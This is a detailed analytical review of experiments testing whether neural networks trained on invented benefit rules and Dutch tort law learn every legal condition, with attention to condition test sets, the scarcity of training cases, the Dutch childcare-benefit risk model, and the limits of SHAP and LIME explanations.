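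Steging and colleagues explain the good results on the simplified benefit by noting that an applicant can fail at most two conditions, only one more than in a single-fail set. This is correct, but the size of the change is clearer from the share of rejections in a multiple-fail set that depend on a single condition. That share rises from less than 1% under the full rule to 44% under the simplified one.

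The simplification also removed 52 noise features and four conditions, so the difference in counts may not be the whole explanation. But the extra conditions and noise hardly mattered when networks had thousands of distance-only rejections to learn from. Networks trained on 50,000 single-fail cases under the full rule scored 97.17%, and those trained on multiple-fail cases under the simplified rule, with about as many distance-only rejections, scored 97.75%.

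Noise does more harm when relevant cases are scarce. When Rijsbosch removed all the noise features from the full task, networks trained on multiple-fail cases improved from about 74% to about 85% on the single-fail test, even though the number of rejections that depend on one condition stayed the same. This may be because 52 irrelevant numbers per applicant make it easy for a network to fit those few rejections one by one, without using the feature responsible for each.

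### Did the networks have enough evidence?

These counts support an objection to the experiment. A network trained on only one example of a person rejected for distance alone has little opportunity to learn the distance condition, so it seems unfair to test it on that condition and count the result as a failure.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) make a general version of this objection in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that unless the training data are certain to support the generalisation that a test requires, nobody can tell whether a failure is due to the model or to a gap in the data that no model could have overcome. They propose a formal standard that divides the computation of the correct answer into small functions, such as "not" and "if … then". A training set is fair if it shows every function with every input it can receive.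 For "if … then", this means all four combinations of true and false. A simple learner that memorises each function's output for each input could then solve the whole task.

This standard is too strict for the pensioner benefit if applied literally, because a memorising learner would need to see every possible amount of capital. A weaker requirement still applies, that the training set should contain cases in which the condition decides the outcome. About a third of the small multiple-fail sets contain no such cases for distance.

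Steging and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 cases to rule out a lack of data. This does not rule it out, because the larger set contains only about 22 distance-only rejections, far fewer than the 200 in the small single-fail set. Their conclusion that the networks are "unable to learn" the two conditions is therefore too strong. Networks of the same shape learned both conditions reasonably well from the same number of cases of a different kind.

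Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, use a similar comparison to find out why language models fail on deliberately difficult test sets. They train the model further on a small number of the difficult cases. If it then does well, the original training data had a blind spot, and if it still fails, the weakness may lie in the model. They found both outcomes, depending on the test set. The failure on age and distance looks like a blind spot, although Steging and colleagues trained new networks entirely on single-fail sets rather than training an existing network further on a few such cases.

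The multiple-fail data do contain evidence about distance. Of the 1,200 rejected applicants in a small training set, about 700 are at the wrong distance (the 200 in the distance group and half of the other 1,000). All 1,200 eligible applicants are at the right distance, whereas only about 600 would be if distance had no bearing on the decision. A statistician who thought of checking patient type and distance together would notice this at once. The networks did not learn the distance condition because it would have helped little. Once a network has learned the easier conditions, it can already clearly reject almost every applicant at the wrong distance for some other reason.

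The scarcity of single-fail cases explains why a network can neglect a condition without losing accuracy, but which conditions it neglects also depends on how hard they are to learn. A random applicant is as likely to fail on spouse as on distance, so a multiple-fail set of 2,400 also contains only about one person whose rejection depends on not being the patient's spouse. Rijsbosch's networks still learned the spouse condition far better than the distance condition. Being the patient's spouse is a single yes/no feature that lowers the loss from the start of training, while patient type and distance help only in combination.

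More recent experiments suggest that networks may fail to learn a rule even when their examples are sufficient to determine it. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), networks learned procedures such as reversing a sequence or adding binary numbers from short examples. For each procedure, the paper calculates how long the examples must be to cover every situation that can arise. Shorter examples cannot determine the rule. In all 72 training runs on short inputs, the networks fitted their examples, but in the 21 runs with examples below this length, none generalized to longer inputs. For binary addition the length is nine symbols, but networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols still learned a different rule, which matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. Similarly, the 22 distance-only rejections in the large multiple-fail set contradict a rule without a distance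 condition, but the networks still largely followed such a rule.

Geiger and colleagues likewise found that standard networks failed on training sets that met their fairness standard. Only networks designed for the task did well, though not perfectly. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is much harder than applying the benefit rule.

If the number of relevant cases is what matters, a developer may not need to replace the whole training set. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tests this on an image classifier that had come to rely on a small patch in the picture. Adding the patch to test pictures of things other than cars changed the classifier's answer on about a third of them. Further training with 50 counterexamples reduced this to about a tenth, while 50 comparable pictures without the patch helped much less. Steging and colleagues compared only pure multiple-fail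 and pure single-fail sets, so their results do not show how many single-fail cases an ordinary training set would need to get the benefit.

Even if the objection is right, the practical finding still holds that accuracy on the ordinary test does not reveal the problem. The objection also explains why, because the ordinary test has the same gap as the training set. Among 2,400 multiple-fail test cases, there is again only about one applicant whose rejection depends on distance alone.

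### What a test of outputs can miss

A good score on a condition test set applies only to applicants who satisfy the other five conditions. In principle, a network could get each condition right in isolation and still accept someone who fails two at once. The ordinary multiple-fail test covers those applicants, so it is worth keeping for more than a first check.

The two sets also cover only the conditions that Bench-Capon had suspected, and the single-fail scores suggest that the networks misapplied others too. The networks trained on 50,000 multiple-fail cases refused about 30% of the applicants who failed only on age or only on distance. If they had applied the other four conditions perfectly, they would have scored about 88% on the single-fail test. They scored 80.98%, so they must also have accepted a fair number of people who failed one of the four supposedly easy conditions.

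An extra condition is harder to detect than a missing one, because a tester can write a test set for each condition in the intended rule but would have to guess what other conditions the network had learned in addition. For example, if a network had learned to refuse applicants with a high value on some noise feature, its scores would drop a little on every condition test, and the tester couldn't identify the feature from those scores.

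Even better test cases cannot distinguish two systems that give the same answer in every possible case. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses systems in which a network recognises things in a picture and fixed rules then determine the conclusion. Such a system can misread handwritten digits and still give the correct sum for every training example. In a driving task, a faulty system can agree with a correct one on every possible combination of green lights, red lights and pedestrians. Such faults matter to anyone who wants to reuse the recognition part elsewhere or needs to know how the system reached its answer. They matter less for deciding whether a network applies the benefit rule, because two networks that would make the same decision about every possible pensioner follow the same rule in the sense that matters to applicants, even if their weights differ.

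## Tests of all six conditions and a childcare benefit task

Steging and colleagues scored their networks only on age and distance, the two conditions that Bench-Capon had found missing. In the same year, Rijsbosch scored networks on all six conditions in a bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised at the University of Groningen. Rijsbosch then repeated the experiment on an invented benefit based on the Dutch childcare allowance.

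### A score for every condition

Rijsbosch trained the networks on 2,400 pensioner cases and averaged the results over 100 runs. Each condition had a test set of 10,000 applicants who satisfied the other five conditions. A network that accepted everybody would score 50% on five of these sets and about 40% on the age set, where nearly 60% of the applicants are too young.

The table gives the percentage scores of the networks with one hidden layer. The middle column follows from these scores if the networks accept everyone who qualifies.

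| Test set | Score after multiple-fail training | Share of failing applicants refused | Score after single-fail training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residence in the UK | 85.18 | 70 | 96.06 |
| Spouse | 84.48 | 69 | 96.05 |
| Capital | 78.77 | 58 | 88.30 |
| Contributions | 76.87 | 54 | 92.80 |
| Age | 59.15 | 32 | 85.73 |
| Distance | 50.53 | 1 | 86.14 |
| Multiple-fail test | 98.64 | | 96.13 |
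| Single-fail test | 74.21 | | 90.24 |

Bench-Capon concluded that the networks learned four conditions and treated the other two as met, since four conditions are enough for about 99% accuracy. This holds for distance, which Rijsbosch's networks ignored almost completely, but they had not fully learned any of the other conditions. Someone who met every requirement except being married to the patient would have received the benefit about three times in ten. The networks did not ignore age entirely, since they rejected about a third of the people who were too young.

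Bench-Capon's single-fail scores already pointed this way, since they fell well short of the 83.3% that four perfectly learned conditions would give. They would fit a network that had learned three conditions perfectly, but Rijsbosch's scores rule that out too. The networks had learned five conditions in part, some much better than others. (The six refusal rates in the table average 47%, which would give 73.6% on the single-fail test. The measured score was 74.21%, so the condition tests account for nearly all of the shortfall.)

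The networks decided 98.64% of ordinary cases correctly despite handling every condition poorly. If a network checked each condition separately and detected each failure at the rate in the table, then with the failure rates that Rijsbosch reports for the training data, it would wrongly accept nearly 100 of the 1,000 ineligible applicants in the multiple-fail test and score about 95%. The actual networks made only about 27 errors of any kind in 2,000 cases. Several failures together must therefore affect the decision more than they would if each condition were checked separately.

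A points system, in which the satisfied conditions add up to a total that must reach a pass mark, would behave like this. Rijsbosch suggests that the networks may have learned a different pattern from the rule, possibly a more difficult one. The pattern may well be easier, because adding up points is very simple for a network. The scores are consistent with a points system but do not prove that the networks learned one, because nobody has compared the networks' outputs with those of an actual points system.

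Training on single-fail cases raised every condition score. The scores for spouse and residence, about 96%, nearly matched the score on the multiple-fail test. As in the replication, the most likely reason is that in both tests the networks rejected nearly everyone who failed, but also about 8% of the people who qualified. The networks were still weaker on the other conditions, particularly age, distance and capital.

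### Larger networks, more cases and no noise

When a network performs badly, developers usually try a larger network, more data or cleaner data. Rijsbosch tried each separately on the multiple-fail set.

| Change | Score on the single-fail test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74% to 75% |
| More nodes in each hidden layer | at most about 80% |
| More hidden layers | networks did not converge |
| No noise features | about 85% |
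| Many more training cases | about 90% |

Extra nodes could not be expected to help much, since seven hidden nodes are enough to represent the whole rule.

Bench-Capon concluded in 1993 that irrelevant features make little difference to performance or rationale. Rijsbosch's results support this for performance, as scores on the multiple-fail test dropped only slightly when noise was added. But removing the noise raised scores on the single-fail test by about ten points, which shows that the noise had damaged the rationale.

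Larger training sets helped most. Rijsbosch used up to 100,000 cases, and networks trained on the larger multiple-fail sets reached about 90% on the single-fail test, though they still accepted about one in five of the people who failed a single condition. Steging and colleagues had obtained only 81% to 83% with 50,000 cases. However, Steging and colleagues also used a lower learning rate, which makes the training program adjust the weights in smaller steps, so training set size may not explain the whole difference.

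Training with the 2,400 single-fail cases also produced a score of about 90%, with the noise left in and no additional data, but it lowered the score on the ordinary test by about two and a half points. With 100,000 single-fail cases, the networks learned the conditions almost perfectly, although they still did slightly better on multiple-fail cases than on single-fail cases.

Rijsbosch concludes that the usual remedies improve the rationale slightly but do not fix it, though a rise from 74% to 90% is more than slight. Rijsbosch also does not test the remedies in combination, so a larger network trained on many multiple-fail cases without noise might do better still.

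### A benefit based on Dutch rules

The pensioner benefit is a single invented rule, and its distance condition is unusually awkward. To find out whether the results depended on it, Rijsbosch wrote a second rule from the conditions for childcare benefit that the Dutch finance ministry lists on its website. An applicant must meet all six:

| Condition | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Nationality | The applicant is Dutch or has a residence permit |
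| Child benefit | The applicant receives general child benefit |
| Registered centre | The child attends a registered childcare centre |
| Hours and rate | The agreement with the centre is for at least 10 hours a week, at €5 an hour or more |
| Work or study | The applicant works at least 15 hours a week or studies, and so does any partner |
| Income | Income is at most €100,000 with one child, or below €200,000 with more |

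(These are the thresholds in the thesis's appendix. The main text instead requires at least 12 hours and more than €10 an hour, but the hourly rates in the data only go up to €10, so nobody could qualify. The failure rates that Rijsbosch reports also fit the appendix.)

In the actual benefit, hours, hourly rate and income affect how much a family receives, with no cut-off for any of them. Rijsbosch turned them into yes/no conditions to get a task like the pensioner one.

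Rijsbosch chose childcare benefit because of a political scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families as suspected fraudsters, leading the government to resign. The authorities had used a self-learning program, the risk classification model, to select applications for checking. Rijsbosch based several parts of the experiment's design on official reports about this program. The program used about 100 indicators, of which about 20 were significant, so the childcare cases have 15 relevant features and 85 noise features. Officials had trained and tested it on 30,000 cases, so Rijsbosch used the same number, with 28,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The features include nationality and number of children because the program used both as indicators. The reports did not give the program's learning method, and Rijsbosch kept the three network shapes from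 the pensioner experiment.

### Results on the childcare task

The next table gives the scores of the one-layer networks, which did best, in the same form as before.

| Test set | Score after multiple-fail training | Share of failing applicants refused | Score after single-fail training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child benefit | 98.12 | 96 | 98.73 |
| Registered centre | 98.11 | 96 | 98.76 |
| Work or study | 85.15 | 70 | 95.38 |
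| Income | 82.83 | 66 | 92.18 |
| Hours and rate | 69.21 | 38 | 94.84 |
| Nationality | 62.85 | 26 | 90.93 |
| Multiple-fail test | 98.57 | | 98.06 |
| Single-fail test | 82.92 | | 94.87 |

The main result recurred in networks trained on multiple-fail cases, which were about 98.6% accurate on ordinary cases but accepted roughly three quarters of the applicants who failed only because they were neither Dutch nor permit holders. Training on single-fail cases again improved every condition score, and this time it lowered the ordinary test score by only half a point. Conditions that depend on a single yes/no feature were again the easiest.

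The condition scores on the single-fail test show that two conditions were learned almost completely, two fairly well and two badly. The total score of 82.92% is misleading because a system that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score almost exactly the same.

The pensioner networks ignored distance, but the childcare networks did not ignore any condition altogether. This made their flaw harder to spot with SHAP, which gave some weight to every relevant feature. One likely reason they used every condition is that none is an exclusive-or. The childcare networks also had more than ten times as many training cases, and Rijsbosch used a different training procedure, so the rules alone may not explain the difference in results.

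The three-layer networks trained on single-fail cases scored about 60% to 64% on every test. Rijsbosch reports that they did not converge, and that Bench-Capon had the same problem. In Rijsbosch's version of the pensioner task, however, three-layer networks trained on single-fail cases scored 89.83% on the single-fail test, so training on such cases does not always fail.

Rijsbosch says the scores for nationality and for hours and rate are low because each condition depends on more than one feature. That cannot be the full explanation, because income depends on two features and work or study on seven, and the networks learned both much better.

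The points system may explain the results for hours and rate. Both have to be high enough, but when points are added together, a large number of hours can make up for a low rate. Nationality is hard to learn for other reasons. It has 194 possible values, only one of which is Dutch, and learning the condition would have improved the networks' training accuracy very little. Going by the failure rates in the thesis, only about 37 of the 14,000 rejections depended on nationality alone, fewer than for any other condition. The number of such cases does not fully explain the results, though, because the networks learned child benefit, with about 56, far better than income, with about 94.

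### The actual risk model

Rijsbosch did not reproduce the tax authorities' program and says that this would be impossible. The two systems also had different tasks. The childcare networks decide whether an applicant is entitled to the benefit. The tax authorities' risk model estimated how likely an application was to contain errors, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, a November 2021 letter to parliament from the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën). The model gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. A second letter from the ministry, sent that December, adds that these staff always made the decision on entitlement.

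The labels came from earlier checks, in which officials had found applications to be correct or incorrect. Unlike the labels for an invented benefit, they were not produced by a written rule, so nobody could have built a test set for each condition. The official list of indicators, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, also includes some that are not conditions for receiving childcare benefit, such as how often an applicant had moved house and how many outstanding debts they had to the authorities.

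Rijsbosch's task and the risk model differ most clearly in how they use nationality. In the task, a network should use nationality because the rule does. The risk model used a yes/no indicator of Dutch nationality, and not being Dutch raised the risk score. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. Rijsbosch deliberately kept such biases out of the generated data and left them to later research.

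In one respect, the ministry's system resembled the networks trained on single-fail cases in the benefit experiments, since a different mix of examples changed what it relied on. According to the ministry, as officials added more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, the indicator had less and less effect on the score, and they removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

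## Dutch tort law, where rules have exceptions

An applicant for the pensioner or childcare benefit has to meet every requirement. Many legal rules also have exceptions, so one more fact can cancel a conclusion that the other facts support. In the same 2021 papers as the replication, Steging and colleagues tested networks on a rule with exceptions from Dutch tort law, which determines when someone who causes damage has to pay for it.

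### The duty to repair damage

The rule comes from articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, and the formula is based on Verheij's *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* (2017). Verheij's main example is a driver who bumps into another car while parking and dents its door. The driver has to pay because the owner suffered damage, the driver's act caused the damage, the act was unlawful, and the act is imputable to the driver, meaning the driver is answerable for it.

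An act can be unlawful because it violates someone's right (here, the owner's right to the car), a statutory duty, or unwritten law on proper social conduct. It can be imputable to a person because of fault, a statute, or common opinion. Imputability based on common opinion goes back to a 1983 decision about a driver who swerved to avoid a roe deer and hit an oncoming car. The Dutch Supreme Court held the driver liable even though he was not at fault.

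The first exception is justification. Someone who acted in an emergency or on a police officer's orders may have violated a right or a statute without acting unlawfully. This exception does not apply to violations of unwritten law because, according to Dutch legal doctrine, conduct violates unwritten law only if it lacks a justification.

The second exception, in article 6:163, concerns the purpose of the violated rule. Licensing rules for dentists exist to protect patients, so if an unlicensed dentist takes customers from a licensed one nearby, the licensed dentist cannot claim the lost income on the ground that the competitor had no licence.

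Steging and colleagues turn all this into ten yes/no features and five conditions:

Duty to repair ⇔ Damage ∧ Causation ∧ Unlawfulness ∧ Imputability ∧ Purpose

| Condition | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Damage | Damage |
| Causation | Cause |
| Unlawfulness | Unwritten ∨ (Statute ∧ ¬Justified) ∨ (Right ∧ ¬Justified) |
| Imputability | Fault ∨ Law ∨ Opinion |
| Purpose | ¬(Statute ∧ ¬Protects) |

Right, Statute and Unwritten stand for the three kinds of violation, and Fault, Law and Opinion for the three grounds of imputability. Protects is true if the violated statute is meant to prevent this kind of damage. (Verheij's list of abbreviations defines this feature the other way round, but the formula only works with the definition given here.)

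### A feature with two roles

Unlike the features of the pensioner benefit, Statute appears in two conditions, with opposite effects. Violating a statute can make an act unlawful, but it can also remove the duty to pay if the statute wasn't meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

This leads to strange results. Suppose the driver who dented the door had also failed to pay road tax. The dent violates the owner's right, which is enough to make the act unlawful. But the driver has also violated a statute that is not meant to prevent dents, so under the formula the driver owes nothing. A driver who had paid the tax would have to pay for the door. A court would presumably apply the exception only to a claim based on the tax law.

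Verheij's own model avoids this problem by assuming that an act is unlawful in only one way at a time. Steging and colleagues generate every combination of the ten features, and in 35 of them the formula yields no duty to repair only because of a statute that the claim does not depend on. In another 256 combinations, a quarter of the total, the act caused damage that nobody suffered. These cases do not affect the test of whether a network learns the formula, because the formula determines the labels, but they do mean that the results are about the formula and only loosely about Dutch law.

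### Counting the cases

Ten yes/no features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, few enough to count by hand how often each condition matters.

A duty to repair requires damage and causation to both be true, which leaves eight features to vary. Imputability fails only when Fault, Law and Opinion are all false, so seven of their eight combinations satisfy it. The other five features have 32 combinations. Eight of these fail the purpose condition, and 16 of the remaining 24 are unlawful. A duty to repair therefore exists in 7 × 16 = 112 of the 1,024 cases, or 10.9%, which matches the published figure.

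The same method gives the number of single-fail cases for each condition. These are the cases a system would get wrong if it ignored that condition and applied the other four perfectly. The last column gives the resulting loss on a balanced test, where half the cases have a duty to repair and the other half are drawn evenly from the 912 that do not.

| Condition | Cases that fail only this condition | Accuracy lost by ignoring it, in percentage points |
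| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage | 112 | 6.1 |
| Causation | 112 | 6.1 |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 3.1 |
| Purpose | 42 | 2.3 |
| Imputability | 16 | 0.9 |

A system that ignored imputability could thus score 99.1%, since imputability seldom fails when any one of three grounds is enough to establish it. In the pensioner task, a system could also score well while ignoring a condition, but that was because most rejected applicants failed several.

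### The two condition tests

Following their three-step method, Steging and colleagues made condition test sets for unlawfulness and imputability. The Unlawfulness set contains all 7 × 24 = 168 cases in which the other four conditions hold, and 112 of them (66.7%) have a duty to repair. Because of the shared feature, a case with a violated statute can be in this set only if the statute's purpose fits the damage. The Imputability set has 8 × 16 = 128 cases, including the same 112 with a duty to repair (87.5%).

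Both the workshop paper and the conference paper by Steging and colleagues swap the definitions of unlawfulness and imputability. They label the formula with fault, law and common opinion as unlawfulness, and the one with the justification exception as imputability. Steging and colleagues' later description of the datasets repeats the swap. Verheij's definitions clearly show that this is a mistake, and Steging's slides for a 2022 seminar at Imperial College London label the formulas correctly.

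The mistake does not seem to affect the results. Varying fault, law and common opinion gives 128 cases, which is the published size of the Imputability set, while varying the features of the other formula gives 168. The names of the test sets therefore match their legal meaning, and only the numbering of the conditions in the text is wrong.

### Results with all the cases and with a third of them

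Steging and colleagues used the same three network shapes as before, now with ten inputs, and again averaged the results over 50 runs. They trained one group of networks on 5,000 cases and another on 500, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases in both. The general test is balanced in the same way, and the unique test contains each of the 1,024 possible cases once. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

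| Training cases and hidden layers | General test | Unique test | Unlawfulness | Imputability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000, one layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000, two layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000, three layers | 99.86 | 99.76 | 99.67 | 99.50 |
| 500, one layer | 98.45 | 97.24 | 92.80 | 91.22 |
| 500, two layers | 99.03 | 98.27 | 95.71 | 94.38 |
| 500, three layers | 98.23 | 96.83 | 92.96 | 91.45 |
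| (Always finding a duty) | 50 | 10.9 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

The larger training set contains every possible case, most of them several times. The perfect scores therefore show that even the smallest network can represent the whole formula, including its exceptions, but they do not show how the networks would handle new cases. Steging and colleagues remark that a simple lookup table would probably be enough if all the cases were available.

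The smaller set is a better test. According to the papers, it covers 35.35% of the possible cases, or 362 of the 1,024. All 112 positive cases (repeated to fill half of the set) and 250 different negative ones would give exactly that number. If the set was built this way, the networks were trained on every case with a duty to repair, and only negative cases could be new.

The scores support this reading. Negative cases make up 89.1% of the unique test and 50% of the general test, so a network that makes mistakes only on negative cases should have an error rate 1.78 times as high on the unique test. Given the general scores, the unique scores should then be 97.24%, 98.27% and 96.85%, and the published figures are 97.24%, 98.27% and 96.83%. The networks evidently recognised practically every real duty to repair and erred by finding a duty where there was none.

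The condition scores can then be converted into the share of failing cases that the networks got wrong.

| Hidden layers (500 training cases) | Non-imputable acts for which they found a duty | Lawful acts for which they found a duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 70% | 22% |
| Two | 45% | 13% |
| Three | 68% | 21% |

Despite a score of 91% on the Imputability test, the networks thus have a serious fault. On average, those with one or three layers would have wrongly held liable more than two thirds of the people whose only ground for escaping liability was that the act was not imputable to them. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability. That is fair for the one- and three-layer networks, but too strong for the two-layer networks, which decided more than half of these cases correctly.

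Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. For the one-layer networks, the standard deviation on the Imputability test was about four percentage points. Each of the 16 non-imputable cases accounts for 0.78 points, so one standard deviation is about five of these cases. Some networks probably learned most of the condition, while others predicted a duty in nearly every case.

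The networks probably learned imputability less well than unlawfulness because they had fewer examples to learn it from. A training set with 250 of the 912 negative cases contains, on average, about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone but only four that fail on imputability alone. Complexity cannot explain the difference, because imputability has the simpler formula.

### How well the networks learned the exceptions

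The exceptions made this task new, but neither test set isolates one. Of the 56 lawful cases in the Unlawfulness set, 28 involve no violation, and the other 28 are lawful only because of a justification. The one-layer networks got about 12 of the 56 wrong on average. They failed to apply the justification exception 43% of the time if all of these errors were in the second group, or 22% if the errors were spread evenly across both groups. The published scores do not show which figure is closer to the true rate.

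There is no test set for the purpose exception, but the other scores limit how many errors the networks can have made on it. On the unique test, the one-layer networks made about 28 errors, 11 of them on non-imputable acts and 12 on lawful ones. That leaves about five for everything else, so they can have missed at most 12% of the 42 cases that depend on purpose alone. The limits are 8% for two layers and 23% for three. The networks therefore learned this exception fairly well from few examples, even though it involves the feature with two opposite roles. A separate test set of 154 cases (the 112 positive ones and these 42) would have measured it directly.

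### Average outputs that do not fit the accuracies

Steging and colleagues also report the three-layer networks' average output on the two condition tests. After training on 500 cases, the average was the correct 1 where the condition held. Where the condition failed, the average should have been 0 but was 0.875 for non-imputable acts and 0.018 for lawful ones. They take the 0.875 to mean that the networks wrongly classified 87.5% of the non-imputable acts as imputable.

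These figures cannot describe the same networks as the accuracy scores. An output below 0.5 means no duty, which is the correct answer in the 16 non-imputable cases. If the outputs for those cases average 0.875, at most four can be below 0.5, and only if those four are just below it and the rest are 1. Even with every other case correct, the network would score at most 116 out of 128, or 90.6%, which is less than the published 91.45%. With outputs near 0 or 1, which are more usual in a trained network, the maximum would be about 89.1%.

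The mismatch for unlawfulness is larger and in the opposite direction. If the average output on lawful acts is 0.018, at most 3.6% of these outputs can reach 0.5. Accuracy on the Unlawfulness test would then be at least 98.8%, provided that the networks classified the unlawful cases as unlawful. The published score is 92.96%.

The likeliest explanation is that the averages come from a single network. The figure 0.875 is exactly 14 out of 16, and 0.018 is 1 out of 56, rounded. One network that got 14 non-imputable cases and one lawful case wrong would produce both figures, whereas averages over 50 different networks would only do so by coincidence. (The first figure is also the share of positive cases in the Imputability set, so it may be a copying error.)

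The conference paper has the same two sets of figures and describes the outputs as averages over 50 runs, so it does not resolve the conflict. Steging's slides also give a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.2582 for imputability. This coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesswork, and it is useful when one answer is much more common than the other. But the figure of 0.875 gives a coefficient of 0.2582 if imputable and non-imputable cases are equally common. With the actual 112 and 16 cases, 14 wrong decisions would give 0.33, and an accuracy of 91.45% would give about 0.54.

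The accuracy scores are the more trustworthy of the two, since the general and unique tests agree almost exactly and the condition tests are consistent with both. By these scores, the three-layer networks were wrong about roughly 68% of non-imputable acts and 21% of lawful acts, whereas the published averages imply 87.5% and 2%. The averages therefore make it look as if the networks learned imputability somewhat less well than they did, and unlawfulness much better.

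## Feature-importance explanations of networks with known flaws

Condition tests require knowing the rule, but SHAP and LIME can score a trained network's features without that knowledge. Condition tests had already identified the flaws in the pensioner and childcare networks, so researchers could check whether the scores would have revealed them too. The scores revealed a condition that a network ignored, but not conditions that a network used incorrectly.

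### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the network's output for copy z and π(z) is a weight, larger for copies that resemble the original applicant. The fitted number wᵢ is the score of feature i. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, ran LIME with 1,500 altered copies per decision and used ridge regression, a linear fit that also penalises large values of wᵢ.

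No linear formula can reproduce an exclusive-or, so LIME's scores for the distance condition depend heavily on the weighting π. Suppose patient type and distance are two yes/no features and a network applies the condition correctly. If all four combinations get the same weight, the best linear fit is flat and both features score 0. If the combination that differs from the applicant in both features gets almost no weight, both features score close to 1.

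SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the network's output for this applicant and its average output. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in some background data. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

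φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. One can picture someone revealing the applicant's features one by one in random order. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i is revealed after the features in S, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before it. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all orderings.

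The Shapley values for one applicant add up to the difference between the network's output for that applicant and its average output. Computing them exactly requires considering every subset of the features, and the 64 features of a pensioner case have 2⁶⁴ subsets, about 18 billion billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast method is known or expected. SHAP tools usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets instead.

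The formula also doesn't specify how the hidden features should vary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". A tool that is true to the model fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones, while one that is true to the data uses values that normally accompany them. The difference matters for the pensioner data, where half of the applicants are eligible, so a 70-year-old is much more likely than a ten-year-old to be married to the patient and to have little capital. If the tool is true to the data, age would get a score even in a network that ignored it, because age helps predict the other features. This would hide the kind of flaw that Bench-Capon found.

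### SHAP and LIME on the pensioner networks

Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to networks from their replication, choosing these tools because both are meant to reflect what the network actually does. They ran SHAP on 500 multiple-fail test cases and averaged the absolute values of each feature's scores. LIME has no method for combining explanations, so they looked at 120 individual LIME explanations, ten for each of the 12 combinations of network shape, training set type and training set size. These did not contradict the SHAP results.

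Their criterion was that the 12 relevant features should have a high impact and the 52 noise features a low one. The table compares the SHAP results for the two features of the distance condition with the networks' scores on the test for that condition.

| Training set | Patient type and distance in the SHAP ranking | Distance test, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-fail, 2,400 cases | patient type not in the top 20, distance no higher than noise | 50.05 |
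| Single-fail, 2,400 cases | both high | 85.77 |
| Multiple-fail, 50,000 cases | both high | 64.44 |
| Single-fail, 50,000 cases | both high | 97.17 |

SHAP exposed the flaw in the networks trained on 2,400 multiple-fail cases. Rijsbosch found the same with a three-layer network, in which one noise feature had more impact than patient type or distance. In the networks trained on 50,000 multiple-fail cases, however, patient type and distance both ranked high, although these networks still accepted most of the people at the wrong distance. Steging and colleagues conclude that they could not have known from SHAP and LIME alone that these networks were unsound. They write that a network can use the right features without using them as the rule does.

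Gender was also missing from the top 20 after training on 2,400 multiple-fail cases, but this is weak evidence of a flaw. Under the correct rule, gender matters only for men from 60 to 64, so it should have a low average score even in a perfect network. Steging and colleagues give the same explanation for gender's low score in the networks trained on single-fail cases.

The networks trained on 2,400 multiple-fail cases scored only 52% on the age test, but Steging and colleagues don't point out any problem with age in those networks' SHAP scores. They do remark on a low SHAP score for age in the networks trained on 2,400 single-fail cases, which had learned the age condition much better, scoring 86% on the test. So even with the small training set, SHAP exposed only one of the two flaws that the condition tests had found.

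The scores for a single decision differed from the averages. Steging and colleagues show the scores for an 84-year-old woman with one missed contribution and £1,569 in capital, who visits her husband, an out-patient, at a hospital 74 miles away. A network trained on 50,000 multiple-fail cases correctly accepted her. Both tools gave high scores to most of the relevant features, and only the missed contribution counted noticeably against her. Gender, patient type and distance scored low. The low score for gender is right, since at 84 she is over the age limit for either sex. But she would lose the benefit if her husband were an in-patient or the hospital were 40 miles away, so under the correct rule both patient type and distance matter to her case. Someone who knew the rule might have become suspicious on seeing their low scores, and then been reassured by the high average scores over 500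 cases.

### SHAP on the childcare network

Rijsbosch's childcare network is another flawed network with a reassuring explanation. After the network was trained on multiple-fail cases, its SHAP summary showed that it used every relevant feature. Simple yes/no and threshold features had the most impact, and features that work in combination had less. Yet the networks scored only 62.85% on the nationality condition and 69.21% on the condition for hours and hourly rate. Rijsbosch warns that the explanation might make someone without enough domain knowledge more willing to accept such a network.

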